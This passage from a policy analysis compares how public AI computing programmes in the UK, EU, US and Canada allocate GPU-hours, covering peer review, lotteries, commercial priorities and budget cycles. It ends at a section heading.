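UKRI calls this method distributed peer review. Reviewers have three or four weeks to rate each proposal from one to five stars, and UKRI advises them to write at least 250 words of comments. According to the *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, applicants receive the comments unedited and do not learn who wrote them. Reviewers may not use generative AI tools because the proposals are confidential. If a reviewer misses the deadline, UKRI automatically rejects their own application.

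Applicants who review proposals might mark down their rivals. UKRI's *AIRR access* (2025), the guidance for the earlier Innovator route, explains that reviewers therefore assess proposals from a different pool. In the open access call, the pools also have separate budgets. A harsh reviewer can still stop another project from getting compute hours, but those hours stay in the other pool, so the reviewer gains nothing. UKRI can also reject the application of any reviewer who consistently gives poor or unsupported scores.

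Astronomers developed this approach to allocate telescope time, a problem much like allocating computing time. In an experiment at the European Southern Observatory, reported in *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning*, Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues (2020) found its results statistically the same as those of a traditional panel. This suggests that a funder loses little by doing without the panel, though it doesn't show that either method picks the best science.

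The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, ran a trial with the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) that compared review by applicants with review by an expert panel on the same 140 or so proposals. RoRI's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes* reports that eight of the ten proposals chosen by applicants also reached the final stage of the panel's review. When applicants did the reviewing, each individual spent about 60 per cent less time on it, but the work moved from a few experts to all the applicants, and each proposal received at least three times as much attention in total. Of the unsuccessful applicants, 60 per cent were still positive about going through the process again.

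The British evidence is strongest on speed. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience* (2025) says a UKRI trial cut about three months from the process, making it 53 to 65 per cent faster than a typical call. The trial covered one funding opportunity, and the evaluation was internal because the unit belonged to both DSIT and UKRI. The government nevertheless plans to extend the method to all of UKRI's research councils, according to RoRI's *UK Government boosts investment in metascience*.

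In *Metascience comes of age*, Coe notes that 66.2 per cent of surveyed applicants in the UKRI trial firmly disagreed that the process would give them appropriate reviewers. AIRR reviewers may get proposals from outside their own discipline, according to its guidance. A quantum physicist can probably judge whether a medical team's computing plan is sensible, but may not know whether the research question is worth asking.

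Five reviewers is also a small number. The Metascience Unit measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1 and found that it rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. With five, it would be slightly above 0.5, according to the standard formula for averaging several people's scores. About half the variation in average scores would then reflect differences between proposals that reviewers agree on, and the rest would depend on which reviewers each proposal got. These figures come from a different call, so they are only a rough guide to AIRR.

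Disagreement among reviewers may especially hurt unusual projects. *Incentives, Quality, and Risks* (2013), an analysis of an NSF pilot in which each applicant reviewed seven others, warns that the method may favour uncontroversial proposals. Suppose three of the materials scientist's reviewers give her five stars and two give her one. Her average is 3.4, and she loses to a safe project that got four stars from everybody. Ordinary panels can have the same problem, but their members meet, so an enthusiast can try to persuade the others. AIRR's applicants can't do this because they never discuss their scores.

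The same analysis describes the risk of a "hostile takeover", in which many allies apply in one subfield and promote each other's work. Separate pools make this harder, because the allies would need to be assigned to review one another across pools.

The method's main benefit for researcher independence is that people outside government write the reviews. Officials cannot choose a friendly panel. But the reviewers must apply the government's criteria, starting with the priority areas, so they have more say over which fusion project wins than over whether fusion should be a priority.

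### The lottery

UKRI also departs from ordinary practice by using partial randomisation, a draw among proposals that have already passed a quality threshold. Suppose a pool has 2 million GPU-hours and the top tier of proposals requests 1.2 million. All of those proposals can succeed, leaving 800,000 hours. If the middle tier has requested 2.4 million, the remaining hours cover only about a third of that, and UKRI can use a draw to choose which projects get them. It can also use a draw in the top tier if those projects alone exceed the budget.

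Supporters of a draw argue that reviewers cannot rank close proposals reliably and that a draw is quicker and more honest. The British Academy, which funds humanities and social science research, began a trial of this method for its small grants in 2022. Its *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) suggested that the change could lead to more ethnically and institutionally diverse award-holders. Those results were early, and small humanities grants differ greatly from million-hour computing projects. The academy extended the method to a second scheme in 2024, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended*.

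The UK Metascience Unit, however, argued in June 2025, after its own simulations and trials, that there was not enough evidence to call partial randomisation a highly effective tool. The method was still used in the open access call the following year. The two may be compatible, since a modestly effective tool may be good enough for breaking ties.

Coe's more basic objection is that if one proposal scores 0.2 of a mark more than another, reviewers have found some difference between them, and a funder that ignores that gap has no obvious reason to respect a gap of a whole mark. A funder can partly answer this by using figures on reviewer agreement to estimate how much scores would shift with different reviewers, and holding a draw only among proposals whose scores differ by less than that. UKRI has not explained how it sets the boundaries between AIRR's tiers, so applicants can't tell whether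 it does anything like this.

A fair draw would also protect unpopular researchers, because nobody could arrange for a particular critic to lose. That protection is weaker here because the joint team makes its decision after the draw, and the call's guidance does not explain how unsuccessful applicants could check what happened.

### The right to pause a project

UKRI and the ministry reserve the right to pause any user's access, even after an award, to make room for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". They promise to give as much notice as possible and to help reschedule the work.

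Some power to pause projects is reasonable for a national machine. In a pandemic, few people would object if vaccine research displaced a study of battery materials for a month. But the clause is broader than the Roadmap's principle about acting in a crisis, because a high-priority project does not have to be urgent. The call also sets no minimum notice and no maximum length for a pause, so a doctoral student with a thesis deadline cannot estimate the risk of delay or insure against it.

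The clause is about other people's need for the machine, so using it to pause a team because officials disliked its findings would be an abuse. This would be hard to prove, because UKRI has no stated duty to publish pauses or the reasons for them. A short public record of pauses, naming the projects that received the hours, would make the power much easier to trust.

### Faster calls and longer awards

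The Sovereign AI Unit ran a very different call in 2025. The government published the *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) on 30 June and closed applications on 7 July, so university and public-sector researchers had one week to answer 17 questions. An independent panel of AI researchers judged the proposals. The priority areas were fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials discovery, and defence and national security.

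One week is little time for someone who needs to find a partner or consult an ethics committee. The call was a pilot for short projects, run while engineers were still testing Isambard-AI, so there was a practical reason to move quickly. Doing so also fitted the Roadmap's aim to "break through bureaucracy".

Neither the AI for Science call that November nor the 2026 open access call listed defence as a priority area. The Sovereign AI Unit's focus areas for start-ups do include "dual-use systems", which have both civilian and military uses. The government therefore still supports defence-related AI with public computing time, but academics applying through the 2026 call had no defence-related priority area to cite.

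UKRI's Turing AI Pioneer fellowships offer each fellow about 500,000 GPU-hours over three years, equivalent to running 19 chips continuously. The open access call can provide nearly three times as many hours, but for at most twelve months. The longer period may do more for independence than more computing power would, because a fellow who gets an unexpected result in the first year can follow it up in the second without having to fit the priority areas of the next call.

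### The Sovereign AI Unit's start-ups

The Sovereign AI unit's dedicated track now serves companies as well as researchers. According to its *Offer Beyond Investment* page, the unit asks start-ups for substantial AI research and development in the UK. It assesses their strategic relevance to the country, growth plans, technical quality and need for computing. Its focus areas include dual-use systems, health, scientific discovery, more efficient computing, and trust and assurance. In an earlier version of the page, the unit offered up to 1 million GPU-hours per company.

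In three months the unit received more than 200 applications for a total of more than 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That is about 335,000 hours per application, and the total is 1.4 times what Isambard-AI could theoretically deliver in a year. Applicants pay nothing for the computing, so they probably asked for more than they would buy. The unit responded in June 2026 by doubling the start-ups' allowance, though it did not give the number of hours before or after.

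This matters to academics because start-ups use the same machines. Salmon reports that London Economics linked the early signs of strain on AIRR particularly to the Sovereign AI allocations.

The unit offers start-ups free computing and also invests in companies. The terms on its website for free computing require checks on the company and compliance with UK law, including copyright law, but mention no claim on later investment. Boardwave, a network for software executives, says that the unit's equity deals, worth up to £20 million each, may include a right of first refusal on future funding rounds, which would let the government take up an investment before other investors could. A company that accepts only computing time does not appear to grant this right.

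Letting an investor distribute public computing time still creates a tension, because the unit may increase the value of its own stake when it gives hours to a company in which it holds shares. The government intends this, and presents computing as one part of a package for founders. But an applicant without investment from the unit may wonder whether it competes on equal terms with companies that have it, and the four published criteria do not resolve this.

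### A new ministry

AIRR changed departments while the open access call was under way. The government's *Machinery of Government changes*, published on 22 July 2026, five days after the call's deadline, announced that DSIT's work would be split between the culture department, the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business and Trade, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). BIST now decides AIRR awards with UKRI.

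BIST is therefore a renamed and enlarged business department, although the call's guidance can give a different impression because at one point it still puts the new abbreviation after the old ministry's full name. The change may affect priorities. BIST's stated job includes supporting firms from basic research through to expansion, so its officials have a strong reason to value projects with commercial prospects. However, the six areas predate the change, and it is too early to see what BIST will do with them.

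When the Roadmap promised dedicated tracks to AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, one ministry was responsible for both bodies and for AIRR. AISI has since moved to the Cabinet Office, so another department now oversees the AIRR capacity it relies on. If capacity runs short, AISI may have to defend its share in negotiations between departments.

### Who has received the hours?

The government does not appear to have published how it divides AIRR's capacity among the tracks, and the Roadmap contains no percentages. There also seems to be no public list of AIRR awards like NAIRR's. Boardwave names seven companies in the Sovereign AI Unit's first cohort, including Prima Mente and Cosine, but does not report how many hours they received.

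The best available figure is London Economics's count of 414 university projects. It counts a 5,000-hour test of new code and a million-hour training run as one project each, so it can't show where most of the computing went. A table of GPU-hours by track, subject and institution would show this without exposing anyone's research plans. It would also show whether the start-ups' larger allowance came out of the academics' share or out of hours nobody else was using.

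## How do competitiveness goals change who gets computing time?

Governments usually justify spending on AI computing partly by promising economic growth. A programme can pursue that aim through its rules on who may apply, which topics qualify, and what benefit applicants must promise. EuroHPC uses all three kinds of rule. Its access rules are set in European law, which ministers have amended twice since 2021 to bring in more companies.

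### How European supercomputers became AI Factories

EuroHPC's founding regulation, adopted by the Council of the European Union in 2021, opened its supercomputers to public and private users. The machines were to serve mainly publicly funded research, public-sector work and, "where appropriate", private innovation by small and medium-sized firms. Companies with ordinary commercial projects could buy time at market prices, but only up to 20 per cent of the EU's share of each machine.

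Ministers gave EuroHPC a new purpose three years later. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024) also requires it to run "AI Factories" in support of a "highly competitive and innovative AI ecosystem". An AI Factory combines a supercomputer suited to training large models with a data centre, courses and staff who help users. EuroHPC must give start-ups and smaller firms dedicated access to these machines. EuroHPC JU (2026), the joint undertaking that runs the programme, reports that by April 2026 it was overseeing 19 AI Factories, representing €2.6 billion of investment, and 13 associated centres called Antennas.

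The second amendment, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), added start-ups and "scale-ups" (young, fast-growing firms) to the main intended users of all EuroHPC machines. It also deleted a requirement that use should focus on civilian applications. The preamble isn't binding, but it shows which arguments ministers wanted on record. In 2024 they praised Europe's support for research in "trustworthy and ethical AI", while in the matching sentence of 2026 they wrote only of responsible innovation in AI.

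### Who may apply, and how long they wait

Companies and scientists now apply for AI computing through separate calls. The industrial call is open only to industry. Academics, research institutes and public authorities use a call named AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects, which is also open to companies that belong to an EU-funded research project. Scientists can also use EuroHPC's older routes for conventional supercomputing, two of which appear at the bottom of the table.

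| Route | Intended users | Size and length of award | How EuroHPC decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small firms, start-ups and beginners from industry | Small, entry-level | First come, first served, within 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Small firms and start-ups used to supercomputers | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours over at most 3 months | First come, first served, within 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Firms with large AI models or applications | More than 50,000 GPU-hours over at most 12 months | Expert panel, with two deadlines a month |
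| AI for Science | Academics, public bodies and firms in EU-funded projects | Fixed amounts over 6 months | Peer review, with a deadline about every 2 months |
| Regular | Projects needing large-scale computing | 12 months | Peer review lasting 4 months, twice a year |
| Extreme Scale | Projects needing extremely large resources | 12 months | Peer review lasting 6 months, twice a year |

The table combines EuroHPC JU's June 2025 presentation *AI Factories Access Policy* with the pages for the individual calls, including its *AI Factories Access Calls* and *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*.

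Suppose a start-up and a university group both want about 20 chips for three months to train a model that reads medical scans. The start-up applies through the Fast Lane on 1 July 2026 and has an answer within the week. The university group applies the same day but has missed the science call's June deadline by one day. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) lists the next deadline as 1 September, with access promised within a month after that. The group may therefore start in October, after the start-up has used up its award.

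EuroHPC deliberately gives companies faster access. In slides from June 2026, EuroHPC JU (2026) describes the industrial routes as designed "to prioritise AI innovators" (start-ups, scale-ups and small firms) with as little paperwork as possible. Scientists wait longer partly because outside experts read every science proposal, whereas staff check Playground applications only for eligibility and technical fit. Peer review gives researchers some protection against an official's preferences, and few of them would want to give it up for large awards. It is harder to see why an academic who needs a modest amount of time for a pilot study should wait months when a company doesn't. EuroHPC does have small Benchmark and Development awards with monthly deadlines and results two weeks later, but they are for testing and writing code.

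The length of awards also favours companies with large projects, which can use a machine for a year, while AI for Science awards end after six months. A scientist who needs a full year has to apply through the Regular or Extreme Scale route and wait four to six months for the review.

Winners of certain challenges run by the European Innovation Council, which funds start-ups, pass the assessment without further evaluation and go to the front of the industrial queue. EU-funded research projects get the same treatment in the science call. As at NAIRR, this benefits existing grant-holders. A scientist with only national funding, or none, has lower priority than colleagues whose subjects already fitted an EU funding programme.

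### Topics and promises

EuroHPC restricts topics less than the British call, which has six priority areas. The AI Factories have a list of strategic sectors that includes health, manufacturing, climate, space, finance, farming, education and the arts, and each factory picks its own specialities. Lithuania's, for example, gives priority to cybersecurity, green energy, smart industry and digital health, according to EuroHPC JU (2025). These choices mostly affect which experts a factory hires and which firms it tries to attract. The science call names no sectors and accepts any research that uses AI models in its workflow.

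The law's one firm rule about content is that only proposals for "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with EU values are eligible for time on the AI machines. The rule was part of the 2024 amendment, and the 2026 amendment kept it. Ministers presumably wanted to keep public machines from being used for abusive surveillance or manipulative products, but such a vague criterion gives assessors a lot of discretion. A researcher who trains a model to deceive in order to study how to detect deception would need an assessor willing to consider the purpose of the work as well as the model.

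The benefits that applicants promise affect their proposals' scores. Reviewers judge science proposals on three criteria: excellence, innovation and impact, and the quality of the work plan. Impact can be scientific, so applicants don't have to promise a product. But a mathematician who expects only to prove a theorem has less to write about impact than an engineer with an industrial partner.

High scores may matter less than early submission. In a predecessor of the science call, EuroHPC JU (2024) scored each criterion out of five and required at least three on each and ten in total. Proposals that passed received computing time in order of arrival until the time allotted to that deadline ran out. The present call also makes awards in order of arrival. If it works the same way, an adequate proposal sent in early can beat an outstanding one sent on the last day. This disadvantages exploratory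 work, but it also limits how much a reviewer's preference for economic benefit can affect the outcome, because all projects above the threshold have an equal claim to computing time.

Companies give back least to the public in published research. EuroHPC's founding regulation requires users to follow open science rules, which broadly means sharing what they learn, but exempts small firms doing private innovation. Users in general must acknowledge EuroHPC in related publications, help with events that spread results, and submit a final report. A start-up can therefore keep its findings private, while a university group that also gets free time has to share them. A start-up that had to publish its methods would probably not apply, so the exemption makes sense if the aim is to build companies. But taxpayers' return then has to come from jobs, products and tax revenue, which are much harder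 than papers to trace to the computing time.

### How much of a machine goes to whom

EuroHPC's access rules normally cover no more than half of the computing time on any machine. The EU pays part of the cost and gets a matching share of the time. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* puts that share at 35 per cent for the smaller machines and up to 50 per cent for larger ones. The countries that paid the rest of the cost decide how to divide the remaining time.

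The June 2025 policy allows up to 30 per cent of the EU's share to go to industrial innovation and up to 25 per cent to AI in science. On a machine where the EU controls half the time, those limits equal 15 and 12.5 per cent of the total. At least 45 per cent of the EU's share remains for other access routes, including those for conventional supercomputing. Companies therefore have a higher ceiling than scientists for AI work, but industry has not displaced scientists overall.

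These are limits, and actual use may be well below them. The limits may also understate what companies can get. If the 20 per cent that EuroHPC can sell for commercial use comes on top of the industrial track, companies could get up to half of the EU's computing time.

A yearly table of GPU-hours requested and awarded, by type of user, would show whether start-ups fill their quota while scientists queue. EuroHPC should have the figures for one. Its governing board, which includes the European Commission and the participating countries, must monitor how much time each category of user gets and can move time between categories. The centres that run the machines must send it usage data every January. The rules may soon change again, because a new committee that supports the access policy held its first meeting on 18 September 2026.

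The board can also set aside the ordinary rules by writing special conditions for projects that are "strategic for the Union". EuroHPC must give direct access on request for health or climate emergencies, crises, and cases that the EU considers essential to its security and defence. Like the British power to pause projects, these exceptions are not limited to emergencies, because "strategic" could cover much more.

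### Gigafactories

The EU next plans to support "AI gigafactories", each with at least three to four times as many advanced AI chips as the largest AI Factories. The balance between public and private money also changes. The EU will pay up to 17 per cent of the investment in a gigafactory's computing equipment, or buy computing time of the same value in advance. Participating countries must at least match this, and a consortium of companies and other organisations pays the rest and the running costs.

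Computing time is shared in proportion to funding. If the EU pays the full 17 per cent and the countries only match it, public bodies will control 34 per cent of the time and the consortium can sell or use the other 66 per cent. However, if a gigafactory is three times the size of an AI Factory, the EU's 17 per cent is slightly more than half of the AI Factory's total computing. Researchers could get as much time as before but matter less to the operator.

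The Council's gigafactory rules protect researchers to some extent. The EU's share of computing time will be free for public bodies, for companies' EU-funded research, and for private innovation by small firms and scale-ups. EuroHPC must reserve time for EU-funded research projects and schedule them first, and its board must act if one type of user gets far less time than its demand justifies. The rules do not repeat the condition about trustworthy and ethical AI, although the board could add one when it sets the terms of access.

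None of the AI gigafactory computing exists yet. EuroHPC opened the competition on 30 July 2026, having at one point planned to open it in February 2026 or later. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) set a deadline of 3 December 2026 for one of its two lots. In November, EuroHPC moved the other lot's deadline to 4 February 2027 because some countries needed more time to get the money through their national budgets.

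### The Genesis Mission

The US Genesis Mission sets priorities mainly by choosing research topics. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, presented it as part of a race for technological dominance, and put the Department of Energy in charge. The order gave the energy secretary 60 days to propose at least 20 national challenges in six fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors. The department announced 26 challenges in February 2026. The order also provides for a yearly review of the list, so topics can be added or dropped about as quickly as NAIRR focus areas.

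The department is building a platform that connects its national laboratories' supercomputers with scientific data and AI models. Outsiders get access mostly as partners, for example through joint research agreements with a laboratory. The order calls for strict vetting of users and clear policies on who owns and may commercialise the results. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Google. A university team can take part if a laboratory wants to work with it or if the team wins a related funding competition. But a professor with an unfashionable question can't get access by sending in a three-page request, as they could with NAIRR.

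The two programmes are connected through NSF, which has tied its own AI work to the mission. So far this has not changed who formally qualifies for NAIRR, because none of NAIRR's four goals requires a project to address one of the mission's 26 challenges. NSF could align the goals with the challenges by publishing a new call. If it did, American academics would lose much of the benefit of having a second place to apply for computing time.

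### Canada, New York and California

Canada has largely kept companies and researchers from competing for the same computing time by funding them separately. The federal government's December 2024 strategy divided C$2 billion into up to C$700 million for commercial data centres, up to C$300 million to help smaller firms buy computing time, and up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers. Researchers cannot count on having the new public machines to themselves, however, because the government also expects industry to use them. In its November 2025 budget, the government likewise described a large public AI system as serving both public and private research.

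Unlike EuroHPC's free access, the C$300 million fund pays only part of a company's bill. A firm that has to pay the rest is unlikely to ask for hours it doesn't need. It can also choose its supplier, so its computing doesn't reduce a university's allocation. Business and research still compete, but earlier, when ministers divide the budget.

Governor Kathy Hochul proposed New York's Empire AI in January 2024 as a way to create jobs and keep the state at the front of AI research, with more than $400 million of public and private money. The shared computer is at the University at Buffalo, and its users come from the universities and research institutes in the Empire AI consortium. The first machine, Alpha, has supported their research since late 2024. Start-ups have no general right to apply. Hochul could present the project to legislators as economic development without reserving any of the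 machine for companies, on the theory that the research and the graduates would lead to jobs.

California's CalCompute puts less weight on growth. Under Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, a consortium of academics, labour representatives, public-interest groups and AI experts is to design a public computing cluster. Its stated aims are to support AI that is safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable, and to widen access to computing. As of late 2026, CalCompute is still a plan. The law made the work conditional on funding from the legislature and required the consortium to report by 1 January 2027. Nobody has yet had to choose between commercial and academic applicants for computing time, so these aims have not been tested.

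### Is the economic case a good one?

People who defend competitiveness goals argue first that taxpayers, who fund the machines, may reasonably expect something back. Some research reaches the public only when a company turns it into a product, and a young firm may fail before that point because it can't pay for a training run. I find the third argument, which is political, the most persuasive.

Ministers fund economic growth more readily than curiosity-driven research. The 2026 amendment raised the EU's maximum contribution to EuroHPC to about €4.1 billion, and its preamble justifies the expansion largely by competitiveness, industrial leadership and strategic autonomy. Scientists use the machines this money buys, so they can gain computing time even if their share falls. If funding justified on economic grounds doubles a programme's computing capacity while researchers' share drops from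 80 to 50 per cent, they still get a quarter more computing time than before.

The main objection to giving companies computing time is that they can buy it from a commercial cloud, while most academics can't afford to. EuroHPC partly addresses this by charging larger firms. *Access calls for AI Factories*, from Finland's LUMI supercomputing centre, explains that the industrial routes are free for small AI firms and that other industrial users can pay for what they use. But EuroHPC decides who pays by a firm's size, not its need. Under the EU's general definition, a company with fewer than 250 staff and little revenue can count as small or medium-sized even after raising a great deal from investors. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, describes the free time as working like an in-kind subsidy, and some of that subsidy probably goes to firms that would have bought the computing anyway.

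Critics also worry that work with no product in view gets crowded out. That can happen only when machines are full, and some are. EuroHPC warns applicants to the science call that parts of its systems may be unavailable because of high demand, and advises them to choose another. This warning and the early strain on AIRR from the Sovereign AI Unit's allocations are signs of competition for the same chips, but neither shows a scientific project losing its place to a start-up.

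There is little evidence yet that the companies' share of computing time produces the growth used to justify it. A 2026 funding call on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, is for a team to identify common measures of the AI Factories' impact and collect the data. By then, EuroHPC had been giving start-ups priority for about a year. The disadvantages for scientists are easier to see in the rules. In AI, scientists wait longer than small firms do and get shorter awards for large projects.

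## How does having to justify the budget shape the research?

Managers of public computing programmes have to justify their budgets long before anyone can trace jobs or tax revenue to the GPU-hours they provide. Governments set budgets for one year or a few years at a time, but a scientific result may take a decade to matter. Managers must therefore repeatedly request funding, spend it, report what users achieved and face a review. This gives them good reason to favour work that will look impressive in the next request.

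### One turn of the cycle

NSF's budget for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, shows how long one budget cycle can take. The White House set out its research priorities in September 2025, and NSF sent Congress its request the following April. A House committee approved a spending bill in May. In July the House Science Committee called in the president's science adviser to discuss the request. The committee's briefing paper, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), lists the questions members wanted answered, including how the budget would affect national security and "global dominance of emerging technologies". The Senate's spending committee published its draft on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year.

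This timetable affects researchers because NSF needs results to cite in April, when a team that began a twelve-month allocation the previous September would be only about halfway through. Progress reports give the programme interim results to cite before projects end. The NAIRR Pilot's first round, with its six-month projects and early updates, suited a programme that had to show its value quickly. The readiness test in NAIRR's review criteria also helps the programme get early results, since a team that is still hiring has nothing to report.

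These rules may exist mainly for reasons other than the budget. A new programme needs early feedback to fix its faults, and awards that researchers aren't ready to use waste scarce computing time. Whatever the reason, the rules put researchers with slow projects at a disadvantage.

Publicity is the last part of the cycle. NSF requires NAIRR's new operations centre to collect and publicise highlights of its users' work. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) gives an idea of what the agency likes to publicise. Its highlights include a Microsoft quantum chip based on NSF-funded theory, a pig kidney transplanted after ten days in a freezer, and a Florida semiconductor project in a region that has since gained a $470 million factory. A member of Congress can grasp any of these in a minute, which is harder with a study showing that a popular method doesn't work.

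### How much money is at stake

The White House has twice asked Congress to cut NSF's regular funding by more than half. Congress refused the first time and had not decided on the second request by early December 2026.

| Budget | White House request | House committee | Senate committee | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, 2026 | $3.90 billion | $7.00 billion | $9.00 billion | $8.75 billion |
| NAIRR pilot, 2026 | No separate sum in the AI chapter | $25 million | $30 million | $30 million |
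| NSF, 2027 | $3.96 billion | $7.00 billion | Modest increase on 2026 | Undecided |

The first request would have cut NSF by 57 per cent from its 2025 level of $9.06 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). Congress settled the budget in January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year. The 2027 figure covers only regular (discretionary) funding. Another $900 million for an Antarctic research ship brings the full request to $4.86 billion.

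In *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, McKenzie (2026) contrasts the Senate draft's modest increase for 2027 with the House committee's 20 per cent cut. The University of Washington reported in an update on Congress that negotiators hoped to finish the final bills before a stopgap law expired on 11 December. In early December Tom Cole, the Republican who chairs the House spending committee, proposed extending the stopgap to 19 March 2027. His proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), contains full-year budgets for Congress and for military construction and veterans' programmes, but not for NSF. If it passes, NSF may not know its budget until nearly halfway through the fiscal year. The negotiators will also have changed, because Democrats will control Congress by then.

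Congress usually sets totals for NSF's large accounts and puts instructions about particular programmes in the accompanying reports. The final agreement for 2026 included $30 million for the NAIRR pilot, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. That is about a third of one per cent of NSF's budget. The Senate committee had written that it "looks forward to seeing its continued evolution", as the Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025) notes. This language is friendly but doesn't commit anyone to a second year of funding.

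Money that Congress has approved may still not arrive. For 2025, Congress provided $234 million, designated as emergency funding, for NSF's large construction projects, but President Trump cancelled it, saying there was no emergency. The same account pays for a national supercomputing facility led by the Texas Advanced Computing Center, which is also helping to run NAIRR's operations centre.

The CREATE AI Act would not remove this uncertainty, because authorising a programme does not fund it. In 2022 Congress authorised $17.8 billion for NSF in 2026, but then provided less than half of that.

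### How NSF makes the case for NAIRR

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of its 2026 budget request, NSF justified the pilot as "a proof of concept for a potential fully operational NAIRR". In its 2027 request, NSF proposes to move NAIRR "beyond the pilot stage to drive US AI innovation and discovery". In both requests, NSF promises that NAIRR will support fundamental and practical research and train workers.

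NSF isn't hostile to independent research in either text. In both, it argues that fundamental research helps AI serve "broad public interests rather than being driven solely by near-term market forces". NSF's list of AI topics also moved slightly towards safety. The 2026 list included the "explainability and robustness" of decisions made with AI, while the 2027 list has "interpretability, control and robustness". A researcher who wants to study how people can keep control of an AI system can now cite the 2027 list.

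NSF requested $655.23 million for AI in both 2026 and 2027. The 2026 request was 3 per cent more than the 2024 figure it was compared with. The 2027 request was a 32 per cent cut, because it was compared with the $965.18 million NSF planned to spend on AI in 2025.

The 2027 request would also cut the computing directorate, the part of NSF that runs NAIRR, by 63 per cent from its 2025 level. Its infrastructure spending would fall by 29 per cent and its research spending by 68 per cent. The research cut could hurt NAIRR's users more, because they rely on grants to pay their staff and to avoid the programme's extra merit review.

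NSF's defenders make a case similar to the White House's, but ask for more money. A coalition of scientific groups asked the House for $9.9 billion to keep America "at the cutting edge of science", according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), and named NAIRR among the infrastructure worth protecting. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* says the money for NSF will help American scientists "continue to be the best in the world". Efforts to save the budget therefore tend to strengthen the argument that science funding helps America compete with other countries, even when the people making those efforts mainly care about basic science.

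The House committee went further in the report accompanying its 2027 bill, telling NSF to give priority to research that fits national security needs, including AI. It also called private partnerships "essential to translate taxpayer-funded discoveries into real-world applications". COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026) describes this as part of a trend away from NSF's basic science mission. COSSA represents social scientists, who have their own reason to worry because the White House wants to close NSF's social science directorate. The House bill neither supports nor rejects that plan, but the House report encourages NSF to study AI's effects on society, work that many social scientists would expect to do.

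Money has already moved within NSF. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, compares NSF's research account in 2024 and 2026, when the total was the same. The directorate for technology and partnerships, which helps turn research into products, grew by 46 per cent to $901 million. The six older research directorates lost a combined 16 per cent, although Congress had said none should lose more than 5 per cent. About a third of that money went to the newer directorate, and most of the rest went to other programmes and running costs. Widder has spent a career arguing for NSF, but the figures support the narrower point that research funding within an agency can fall even when Congress protects the agency's total.

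AI has fared better than most subjects. Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, told the July hearing that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports both his statement and the new money for AI. A chemist seeking funding therefore has a reason to add AI to the next proposal.

### What the operations centre has to show

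The San Diego centre can receive up to $35 million over as many as five years. Continued funding from NSF depends on NAIRR's priorities, the centre's performance against agreed milestones and the money available. The centre can influence only its performance, so it could meet every milestone and still lose its funding if Congress cuts NSF's budget or the White House loses interest.

The centre must give NSF a detailed plan after three months and an updated plan for measuring success after six. If the schedule began with the announcement in September 2026, the updated plan is due around March 2027 and the main review around September 2028. NSF may visit the centre for that review, and the two will agree new milestones afterwards.

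NSF has left the centre to develop the measures, in consultation with NSF's own management office, but suggested some examples:

- the number of users, students, researchers and resource suppliers;
- how widely users are spread across the country;
- important innovations, patents and discoveries;
- start-ups based on research that NAIRR supported;
- regional innovation and jobs;
- growth in the share of papers at leading AI conferences that acknowledge NAIRR.

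NSF describes the first two as measures of activity and the others as longer-term outcomes. Two years is too short for most patents and start-ups, so the 2028 review will probably rely heavily on how many people the centre has served and where they live. Ten small teaching projects will raise those numbers more than one large experiment. This emphasis could help students and smaller colleges, which have often lacked access to good machines, but it is less helpful to a team that needs half a million GPU-hours for one difficult question.

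The measures are supposed to reflect NAIRR's four goals. Three of them (discovery, the workforce, and the use of shared resources) have obvious counterparts in the list, but the fourth, which covers interpretability, security and trust, does not. A breakthrough in any of these areas could count as a discovery, but the centre would have to add its own measure to show steady progress.

The conference measure has a different weakness, which is that it also depends on how much companies and foreign universities publish. Suppose 100 of 10,000 papers acknowledge NAIRR in one year, and 130 of 15,000 do so the next because these other groups published more. NAIRR has supported 30 per cent more papers, but its share has fallen from 1 per cent to less than 0.9 per cent. The centre could also raise the figure by reminding users to add an acknowledgement, without changing any research.

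The suggested measures would barely count some valuable work. A failed replication, in which a team repeats a published study and doesn't get the same result, can save other teams months of work, but it creates no product, and conferences often prefer new methods. A theorist may need five years to explain why large models generalise, but the centre's main review comes after two years. If a team finds that an AI product is unsafe, the best outcome may be that a company delays a launch, but none of the measures counts prevented accidents.

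Some of these kinds of work are more visible than others. Leading conferences publish research on security flaws, and NSF publicised the NAIRR project on manipulated coding assistants. A good replication can also establish a researcher's reputation. The difficulty is greatest for careful work that reaches a modest or unwelcome answer.

### When the score pulls effort away

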